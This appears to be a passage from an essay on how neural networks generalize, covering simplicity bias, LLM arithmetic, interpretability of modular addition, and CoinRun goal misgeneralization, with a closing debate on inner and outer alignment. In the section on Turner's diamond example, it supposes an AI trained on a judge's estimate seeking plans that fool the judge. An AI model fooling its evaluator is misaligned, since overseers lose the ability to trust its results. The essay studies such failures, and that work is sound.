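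But they also argue that most standard methods don't work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, such as a class of functions or a prior, and one can often prove that the method does about as well as possible *relative to that model*. Cross-validation, for example, is better than anti-cross-validation because it reliably finds the best of the candidates the user supplies, even though no theorem guarantees that any of them is good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that there is no absolute justification for any particular class of functions.

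Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Hume thought every induction relies on the same assumption, that nature is uniform. Sober replied that every induction relies on *some* assumption, but it may be a different one each time. A doctor and an astronomer can each defend their own assumptions without defending a principle about the whole universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each of these local assumptions needs support, which may depend on further inductions, so the sceptic can still object.

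Their account suits a statistician who writes down a model and can explain why it fits the problem. It is less helpful to people who train large neural networks. A big enough network can represent almost any function of its inputs, so its class of functions is like the last row of the table above, where the bound is useless. Nobody wrote down which of those functions the network is biased toward, either.

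### Real data are not random

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, test whether real datasets look like the random ones that dominate the theorem's average. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hardly any random data can be compressed. Among all strings of $n$ bits, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ can be produced by a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string. For $k = 20$, that limit is about one in 500,000.

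They then use trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. If a model gives the correct label a probability $p$, one can store that label in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 correct yes-or-no labels, the labels take about 152 bits instead of 1,000. One also has to store the model, but if that takes 500 bits, the total is about 650.

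Goldblum and colleagues apply this method to several tables of data and to two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed total, including the network and the decoding program, is well below the size of the plain list of labels. Random labels would almost never compress this much.

The structure also seems to be similar across kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables lack the spatial patterns of photographs, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simple functions can handle many unrelated problems.

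This is strong evidence that the uniform average poorly describes the data people actually collect. It wouldn't persuade Hume's sceptic, because it comes from past datasets, and people mostly collect data where they already expect a pattern. It also doesn't help us choose between the intended function and an equally simple rival, because both produce the same training labels and so the same data to compress.

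### Which functions does an untrained network compute?

A network's bias is easiest to measure when its whole truth table is small enough to write out. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Its truth table has 128 rows, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They set the network's weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

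Some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion trials would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the most likely function is about $10^{39}$ times as probable as the least likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, since no feasible number of trials could produce the rarest functions.

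To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, with the rows in a fixed order, and counted how many different patterns a compression algorithm found as it read along the string. A repetitive string scores low. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

Mingard and colleagues treat these frequencies as a prior. $P(f)$ is the probability that the network computes $f$ when its weights are random. If $S$ is the training set, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each function after training:

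$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ fits every training example and 0 if it doesn't. $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, which is also the chance that a network with random weights would fit the examples without any training. For each function that fits, $P(f \mid S)$ is therefore $P(f)$ divided by the constant $P(S)$. This idealized form of training amounts to drawing random weights until some fit the examples.

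With 64 of the 128 rows for training, $2^{64}$ functions fit the data, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$. The data rule out most wrong functions. A function that is wrong on ten of the 128 rows fits only about one in 1,500 of the possible training sets. But there are so many such functions that about 150 billion of them fit any given training set. Functions that are wrong on more rows are even more numerous, so a learner that picks at random from all the functions that fit does no better than chance on the other 64 rows.

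### Turning the bias down

Earlier studies showed that networks favor simple functions and generalize well, but not that one causes the other, because nobody had a good way to change the bias toward simplicity. Mingard and colleagues found that, in networks that apply the tanh function at each layer, they could change it by varying the spread of the initial random weights. With a wide spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite width, depth and spread, every function becomes equally likely.

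The experiment compared two sets of ten-layer networks, identical except that the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 in one set and 8 in the other. Each network trained on 64 rows until it made no errors on them, and was then tested on the other 64. The experiment used 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

The networks with the wider spread made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. With a spread of 1, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while with a spread of 8 the learned functions were usually more complex than it. In a related test with 100 training rows and 10,000 samples, one kind of network found only solutions with a complexity below about 70, and the other found only solutions above that.

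The networks with a wide spread still had a strong bias towards simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the journal version of the study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. This wasn't enough to offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity, which is roughly $2^K$ at complexity $K$. If each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and an untrained network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. This is roughly what happened with a spread of 1. If the probability falls a little more slowly, as $2^{-0.8K}$, an untrained network is about 1,000 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50.

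Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict what training would produce. They multiplied it by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and the result closely matched the range of functions that the trained networks had learned. This suggests that most of the bias came from the architecture and initial weights rather than the search procedure.

They found the same pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A wider spread of initial weights led to more errors, and for the digits the difference shrank when they randomized some labels to make the task more complex. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the explanation is less certain there. They were also all far smaller and simpler than current language models. The journal version suggests that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably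 comes from further biases that arise during training. However, Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, an earlier language model, favored number sequences with short descriptions, and that language models with random weights did too.

### When the bias points the wrong way

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. Mingard and colleagues found an example when they trained a network on 16 of the 32 rows of a five-input truth table. The target was parity, which depends only on whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd or even, so changing any one input changes the answer. Although parity is easy to state in a sentence, the network's bias worked against it, and the network did worse than random guessing on the unseen rows.

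Two of their other five-input targets show that the network's simplicity bias doesn't always match what people find simple. One has the truth table 0011 repeated eight times, or "the fourth input is 1", and the other has 1001 repeated eight times, or "the last two inputs are the same". Most people would call both rules simple. The network generalized well on the first but much less well on the second, which never came up in 100 million random settings of the weights. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 rows for training, the network learned both the second kind of rule and parity well, so enough data can overcome the bias.

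The bias helps, then, when the intended function is simple in the network's terms. As with green and grue, simplicity depends on the terms used to describe the function, and here the architecture and initial weights set those terms.

A learner that prefers simple rules can also miss an intended function that is fairly simple, because an even simpler one may fit the same examples. Suppose the committee in the first example really decides by majority. In a language with "and", "or" and "not", the shortest of the eight rules that fit is "Ben and Cora both vote yes". A learner that always picks the shortest rule would be wrong on two of the three hidden rows, which is worse than guessing would do on average. A stronger simplicity bias would not help, but one more example would if it showed Ann and only one of Ben and Cora voting yes. The designers would have to realize that they needed that example,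 which is easy with eight rows and much harder with photographs.

Mingard and colleagues mention this problem in their preprint as shortcut learning, in which a network learns a simple rule that works on the sample data but fails more generally. In both the preprint and the 2025 version, they also warn that too strong a bias can make complex functions hard to find. They do not measure how often this happens in practice, because in both versions they ask why networks generalize at all, and mostly test them on rows from the same truth table. Waters and Honenberger make the more general point that a bias improves accuracy only if it has the right direction, type and strength for the task.

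People also have a simplicity bias, and it doesn't always match a network's. In preregistered experiments, Piasini, Liu and colleagues asked people to choose between two explanations for uncertain data (*How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, 2025). People tended to choose the simpler one, even when this made them perform worse. Certain artificial neural networks did not keep the preference in those conditions. Designers who see one obvious rule in their training data may therefore be relying on a preference that the network doesn't share.

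## Networks trained to add

A truth table with seven inputs has 128 rows, so researchers can check a network on all of them. They can't do that for ordinary addition. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts 10 billion questions for five-digit addition alone. People agree on the answer to every one of them, so we know the intended function exactly, but we don't know which function a trained network computes.

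### Numbers longer than those in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument about plus and quus to tests of language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. In their view, a good score on new examples, even unusual ones, only adds to the list of checked cases. They conclude that benchmark success can't by itself establish that a model has acquired a rule.

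They also predict that a model that has the addition rule should keep adding correctly as the numbers get longer, or get gradually worse as it runs short of memory or precision. A model that has only picked up patterns in its training data should fail suddenly. This prediction doesn't follow from Kripke's argument. His sceptic holds that the examples leave the rule open, not that learners will choose a wrong one, and Jones does answer 125.

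Barman and colleagues also draw on *Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023), which presents a theorem that language models can't learn the full meaning of "every". One version of the theorem assumes a prior that spreads probability evenly over all hypotheses. That assumption alone rules out learning about unseen cases, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, so this version has little bearing on networks with strong biases.

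The prediction therefore has to be based on experiments. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on 50,000 sums each and tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
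| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, SmolLM, Llama and Lucie got nearly all the sums right within the trained lengths, but GPT-2 and OPT got only about a third right. The paper's description of the models as near ceiling at these lengths therefore doesn't fit GPT-2 or OPT.

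They then tried six remedies, three of them on addition. For the three smallest models, they replaced the text of each number with a numerical code and added a separate decoder that produced the answer column by column. This raised accuracy to about 59% with one or two extra digits but left it below 2% with three or four. For the other three models, they kept the text and added numerical information to it, and accuracy with three or four extra digits was between 0.1% and 10.4%. The best result came from an "Abacus" encoding, which marks each digit's column. Qwen3-0.6B then got 72.9% right with one or two extra digits and 34.2% with three or four.

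They tested the other three remedies on a different task, deciding whether every number in a sequence is positive. They stated the rule in the prompt, trained a network on the intermediate steps, and changed the function the network uses to score earlier tokens. Stating the rule helped on short and moderate sequences, and training on the intermediate steps let the network handle longer sequences before it failed, but accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

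### A different rule or a practical limit?

Most people can't add two 40-digit numbers in their heads, but nobody concludes that they mean something other than addition by "plus". Linguists distinguish competence, which is knowing a rule, from performance, which is what someone manages to do with it on a given occasion.

In one sense, a network that gets 21-digit sums wrong has learned a function other than addition, because its outputs differ from the correct sums. By that standard, so has a person who makes mistakes when adding in their head. The harder question is whether the network contains a procedure that would add numbers of any length correctly if it could read them properly.

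Something specific must go wrong just past the trained length, because accumulated errors in individual digits would lower accuracy much more gradually. If a model got each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get about 82% of 20-digit answers and 80% of 22-digit answers completely right. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell from 76% to zero over a similar increase in length.

The Abacus result suggests that part of the difficulty is lining up the digits, since the encoding contains nothing about carrying. Barman and colleagues accept that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the numbers and adding them. They also say that the encoding acts as an inductive bias, which seems right, because treating all columns alike makes it easy to do the same thing in the next column. But the network needed retraining to use the encoding, so the result doesn't show that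 the original network had a general procedure it couldn't apply.

A network's mistakes can also help show what it computes. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. It got about 86% of the digits right, and most of its mistakes were off by one. The carry into a column depends on the total of all the columns to its right. For example, if that total is worth 1.51 units of the column, the carry is 1. The network seems to estimate this total slightly inaccurately and then round down, so it makes most of its carrying mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number.

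Wen and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. They raised accuracy to 89.6% by checking the probes' readings against each other and overriding inconsistent digits. In a related test, replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%. The errors therefore look much more like mistakes in carrying out addition than like quus, which gives 5 for every large sum. However, this evidence comes from a model that can mostly add, and may not explain the sudden collapse in the smaller models.

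### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues want evaluations to test directly whether a model can form a general rule and apply it. They paired each of 214 school word problems with a new problem that has the same structure. In one of the original problems, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first has to write the formula $(a-b-c)d$ and then use its own formula on a problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks.

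Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the new problems directly, 91.6% and 90.2%. When they used their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that the direct scores did not show. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5% when the largest quantities had 13 digits. Of the 191 correct formulas it had written, it applied 181 correctly with the original quantities but only 90 with the large ones. A model that has the right formula but gets the wrong result has made a calculation error, so these failures are better evidence of limited performance than of a different rule.

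In another test, the prompt gave the models a rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down the state after every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Even the correct sums rarely came from following the rule. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums had correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps lead to 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460. Some process not shown in the written steps must have produced that answer.

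People can add very long numbers if they have paper. Written steps help these models less reliably:

| Model and task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 35-digit sums | 26% | 14% with its own steps, 39% with the supplied rule |
| Llama-3.1-8B, up to five small operations in a row | 27.5% | 97.2% with the steps listed for it |

Llama got 99.6% of the individual operations right in isolation, so most of its difficulty answering directly came from combining them without writing anything down. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three training stages of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sums of two to six digits. Written steps significantly improved accuracy only at the last stage, by 6.2 percentage points. Steps written by the last-stage model also helped the two earlier versions, so the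 quality of the steps matters.

Barman and colleagues turned off Qwen's extended reasoning mode and didn't allow tools. All these models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A model that can write and run a short program can get long sums right, because ordinary software does the adding. This solves the practical problem but leaves open which function the network would compute without the program.

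### Adding by turning a circle

How a network computes its answers cannot be determined from its behavior alone, but researchers can also examine its weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a small network trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

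They found that the network works roughly as follows:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far each step of 1 moves around the circle.
2. It combines the coordinates of the two points to get the angle $w_k(a+b)$, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of two angles, such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
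3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. It does this on five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

One circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

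Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others. Scores calculated from the formula also gave a lower test loss than the network's own scores.

Before it learned this method, the network memorized its training pairs and did badly on the rest. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. While it was memorizing, the network computed a function other than addition that still fit every training example. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later removed the memorized part, and without a penalty of this kind the late improvement didn't happen. Nothing in the penalty refers to addition, but it favored the function the researchers wanted.

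### The same answers by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network can produce a different method. They call the method described above the Clock. A similar network with constant attention, which always gives the inputs the same weight, used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

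On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds these angles to get 390°, which is equivalent to 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two positions, which is inside the circle at 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the line through the center at 15°, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" that contains the midpoint.

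This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are different. The Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles. With one circle it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%. Its score for an answer on one circle is

$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

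Of the two methods, only the Pizza produces scores that depend on how far apart the inputs are, so Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence in the correct answer varied with that distance. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

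The method a network learns depends partly on its design and partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. The Pizza is a different method for computing the same function, because a function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs. Knowing the method still helps predict which inputs the network will get wrong if part of it is damaged.

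McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are not really different, because both narrow down the answer by combining several partial clues. Similarly, a positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. Whether two networks use "the same method" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Unlike Quine's rival translations, the more and less detailed descriptions are compatible.

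### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and the methods researchers find inside them are messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on short problems such as 226 − 68 and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even or falls within some range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the correct answer usually gets the largest total increase. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

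Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, based on *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), gives a tidier account of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and uses the same addition module for months, weekdays and plain sums. Changing the module's output changed the month the model gave, but Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their normal size. Goodfire calls the account incomplete.

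The circular and heuristic accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers also responds to a position on the circle with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. They acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, and that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication with a suitable number format learns an explicit carry. It argues that the models with heuristics had never been trained on data that required systematic carrying.

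Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Dalton could read the carries in Olmo-3 with probes, but swapping the apparent carry between matched problems gave the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 cases with one method, and never with another. The probes may have found a by-product of the calculation, or the swaps may have missed the right place. Barman and colleagues similarly found that extra numerical training raised a probe's accuracy on the last digit of the sum from 12.7% to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

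Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their method for tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the resulting diagrams as hypotheses to test by changing the model.

### Addition or addition modulo 113?

Researchers have learned about as much about the small network as inspection could reveal. They have identified its procedure and shown that it works for all 12,769 pairs because the combined score peaks at the correct remainder for each one. Nobody has an account this complete of how a large language model adds.

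Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113. Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers below 57. Her sums are at most 56 + 56 = 112, so the network's output matches her answer every time. For 68 + 57, it outputs 12, because 125 − 113 = 12. Addition modulo 113 therefore fits all her examples as well as ordinary addition does, and it is much less contrived than quus.

Someone who had worked out the method from the weights could warn her about this without trying any larger sums, whereas testing would reveal the problem only if a test sum reached 113. But the weights don't show whether 12 is a mistake. It is the correct answer for Nanda and colleagues, who wanted addition modulo 113, but it would be wrong for a shopkeeper adding up a bill, even though the network and its procedure are the same.

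## The coin at the end of the level

A network's weights don't record what its designers wanted, but the designers can record it in a program that scores any outcome. Reinforcement learning in video games usually works this way, and the game CoinRun shows how much a written objective determines.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The player starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. There are obstacles in between, some of them moving, and hitting any obstacle is fatal. The player is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The paper says the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", which doesn't distinguish getting the coin from getting to the end.

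Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the coin from the end of the level. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin.

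They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one. Falling into a pit would instead be a capability failure. As with the cow detector, more tests under training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

An agent that runs right will hit some misplaced coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment and tested their trained agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude policy that cycled randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

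### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

The reward at stake in those levels was small. Suppose an agent always ran right and hit 55.5% of the misplaced coins by accident, like the crude policy. It would miss the coin in 44.5% of 2% of the levels, or about 0.9% of all training levels. (This is only a rough guide, because the two teams measured accidental successes differently.)

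The extra levels also left many rival functions consistent with the training data. One rival gets the coin in levels that closely resemble the 2% and runs to the end in all others. The agents could have learned something like this but mostly didn't. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for an agent whose training coins were all in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent could have learned to search only that part, but it found coins anywhere in the level.

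So inductive bias led the agent away from the intended goal in the original training, but toward it once the levels varied a little. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because it uses simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. Running right may have been the easiest goal that fitted the original levels, and getting the coin may have been the easiest that fitted the varied ones. This is plausible, but neither study measured how simple the goals were for the network.

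A little variety in the training examples isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues put a piece of cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, and after training the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position over a larger area during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

### What the written reward settles

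Let $R(s)$ be the reward for the coin in state $s$ of the game, and let $R'(s)$ be an equal reward for first reaching the right-hand end. Leaving out some details, training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t)\right]$$

where the average covers the training levels and the states $s_t$ that the agent visits in them. The program for $R$ returns a number for every possible state, but only the visited states affect $J$. In all of them $R$ and $R'$ are equal, so replacing one with the other would change nothing.

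If the designers had added a line of code that gave a reward of 1,000 for a coin in the middle of a level, the line would never have taken effect, because no training level had such a coin. The same training run would have produced the same agent. A correction to the reward function can't correct the model if it applies only to situations that never come up in training.

However, the reward function provides a standard for new cases. Anyone can run the code on a level with the coin in the middle and see that the agent scored nothing. A labelled dataset can't be used like this, because a loss function needs a label to compare answers with, and a new photograph has no label until somebody supplies one. Human ratings fall in between, because designers can ask people to rate a new case, but the raters may disagree or have no settled view.

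The code is the standard only because the designers accept it as one. If they had wanted a fast runner and used the coin only to mark the finish, running past a misplaced coin would have been correct, and the reward function would have scored the new levels incorrectly.

Coded rewards can also fail to cover a case. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there). The reward was for a yellow line, so it doesn't determine which object the agent should prefer, and someone has to decide whether color or shape mattered.

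Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply this kind of decision after training. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, used unrewarded images from 50 of the changed CoinRun levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin. It could then show a person one typical image for each and get one bit of information from the person's choice. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

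Their claim that this solves the CoinRun problem without new reward information is too strong, since the better agent relied on a person's choice about the new levels and still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them. But the result shows how little information may be needed once a system has found the right two candidates. Finding them required access to levels where the coin was not at the end.

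### Is this an outer or an inner failure?

Alignment researchers disagree about how to classify failures like the CoinRun agent's. It looks like a standard case of inner misalignment, since the reward was correct and the agent acted on something else. But its classification depends on which definition is used, and John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger and Richard Ngo used different ones in an online discussion that Wentworth started, although they weren't discussing CoinRun itself.

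Wentworth judges an objective together with its training data. If a trained policy behaves badly in use, either it was the best possible policy in training or the search missed a better one. In the first case the objective and data rewarded the wrong thing, which is an outer failure. If the search is perfect, every failure is of this kind. His example is evolution. Wanting birth control did no harm to our ancestors' reproduction because they didn't have it, so he regards the effect of that desire today as an outer failure. Running right was about as good as any policy in the original CoinRun levels, so by this standard the designers' objective and data were at fault.

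Ngo objected that training can never include everything that happens in use, so this definition makes almost every failure an outer one. Wentworth replied that the two environments don't have to be identical, as long as the training procedure can handle the changes that matter. Ngo preferred to call bad behavior an outer failure if the reward function, or a natural extension of it, would have scored it highly. He used "inner" only for failures in which the model deliberately chooses the behavior to further its own goals, and called everything else a robustness problem.

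Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Unlimited data includes every situation the model will meet in use. Wentworth pointed out that this definition leaves open how common each situation is. Suppose identical medical scans come from patients with cancer 60% of the time in one hospital and 10% in another. If the model must answer yes or no, the more accurate answer depends on the share of scans from each hospital, however many scans there are. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger proposed using the environment the model will actually face. This makes the definition precise, but designers often don't know that environment in advance.

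| | What makes a failure an outer one | Verdict on CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | The best policy in training behaves badly in use | Outer |
| Hubinger | The best policy would behave badly even with unlimited data | Not outer, if people want the coin |
| Ngo | The reward function would score the bad behavior highly | Not outer; inner only if the agent deliberately pursues a goal of its own |

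Ngo later set out several other definitions in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). Under the simplest, competent but undesirable behavior is an inner failure if the original reward function gives it a low score, so CoinRun is an inner failure. Another definition depends on whether the failure came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from inductive bias. None of the rewards in CoinRun was incorrect, so this definition attributes the failure to inductive bias, even though changing 2% of the levels was enough to overcome most of that bias. Ngo also warns that when a new environment is very different from the old one, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it.

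These definitions can all describe the same events, so the choice between them matters mainly for deciding what to fix. One could also drop the separate terms and treat alignment as the single problem of how a model generalizes from the data its designers give it. This view seems to fit CoinRun well, and it also covers labelled datasets, but each of the three definitions makes a distinction that this view would lose.

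Wentworth would lose the least, because he already judges the objective and data together. But he could no longer distinguish a bad objective from a search that failed to find the best policy. Hubinger could not ask whether a reward function is right before anyone has chosen the training levels. That question is useful in CoinRun, because designers learn from the answer that they should change the levels rather than the code.

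Ngo's account would not distinguish an agent that runs past the coin from one that falls into a pit, since both generalize badly. Langosco and colleagues argue that the first kind of failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

### Does the reward have to describe the goal?

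Alex Turner thinks dividing alignment into outer and inner problems makes it harder than it needs to be. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticizes a plan in which designers first write an objective that captures what people want, then train a model to care only about that objective. He argues that neither step is necessary. "Loss functions chisel circuits into networks," he writes, so a loss function doesn't have to match the goal that designers want the model to learn.

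He also thinks the plan would be dangerous if it succeeded. Suppose designers want diamonds and train an AI to make plans that an intelligent judge expects to produce many diamonds. If the training works perfectly, the AI cares about the judge's estimate and not about diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge. Turner would rather use whatever rewards lead an AI to care about diamonds, even if those rewards are a poor description of the goal. He points out that people didn't get their values by adopting the brain's reward signal as their goal.

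CoinRun supports part of this, since the correct reward didn't produce the intended behavior, and changing the levels helped without any change to the reward. But the coin reward was useful as a test, because it showed that the agent had failed on the new levels. Designers who follow Turner's advice can train with a reward that doesn't match their goal, but they still need a way to recognize success in new situations.

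Treating alignment only as a matter of generalizing from data would also leave out part of Turner's view. That approach treats rewards as evidence about which function the designers want, whereas Turner thinks a reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The same levels and rewards in a different order could therefore produce a different agent, even though they contain the same information about what the designers want.

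### What is the frog snapping at?

The claim that the CoinRun agent was "really" trying to reach the end all along resembles claims about animals that the philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned in *Against Darwinism*. Frogs snap at flies and eat them. In a place where nearly all the small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so natural selection favors both equally. The frog's target might also be "flies or airgun pellets", if no pellets ever came its way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

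Fodor contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor concludes that it can't select *for* one of two traits that always occur together. He considers this a serious fault in the theory that organisms' traits are adaptations.

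CoinRun's designers are like the grandmother, since they had the coin in mind. Their intention determines what they were selecting for, but it doesn't make the coin the agent's target, just as her interest in prices doesn't change the zinnias' roots.

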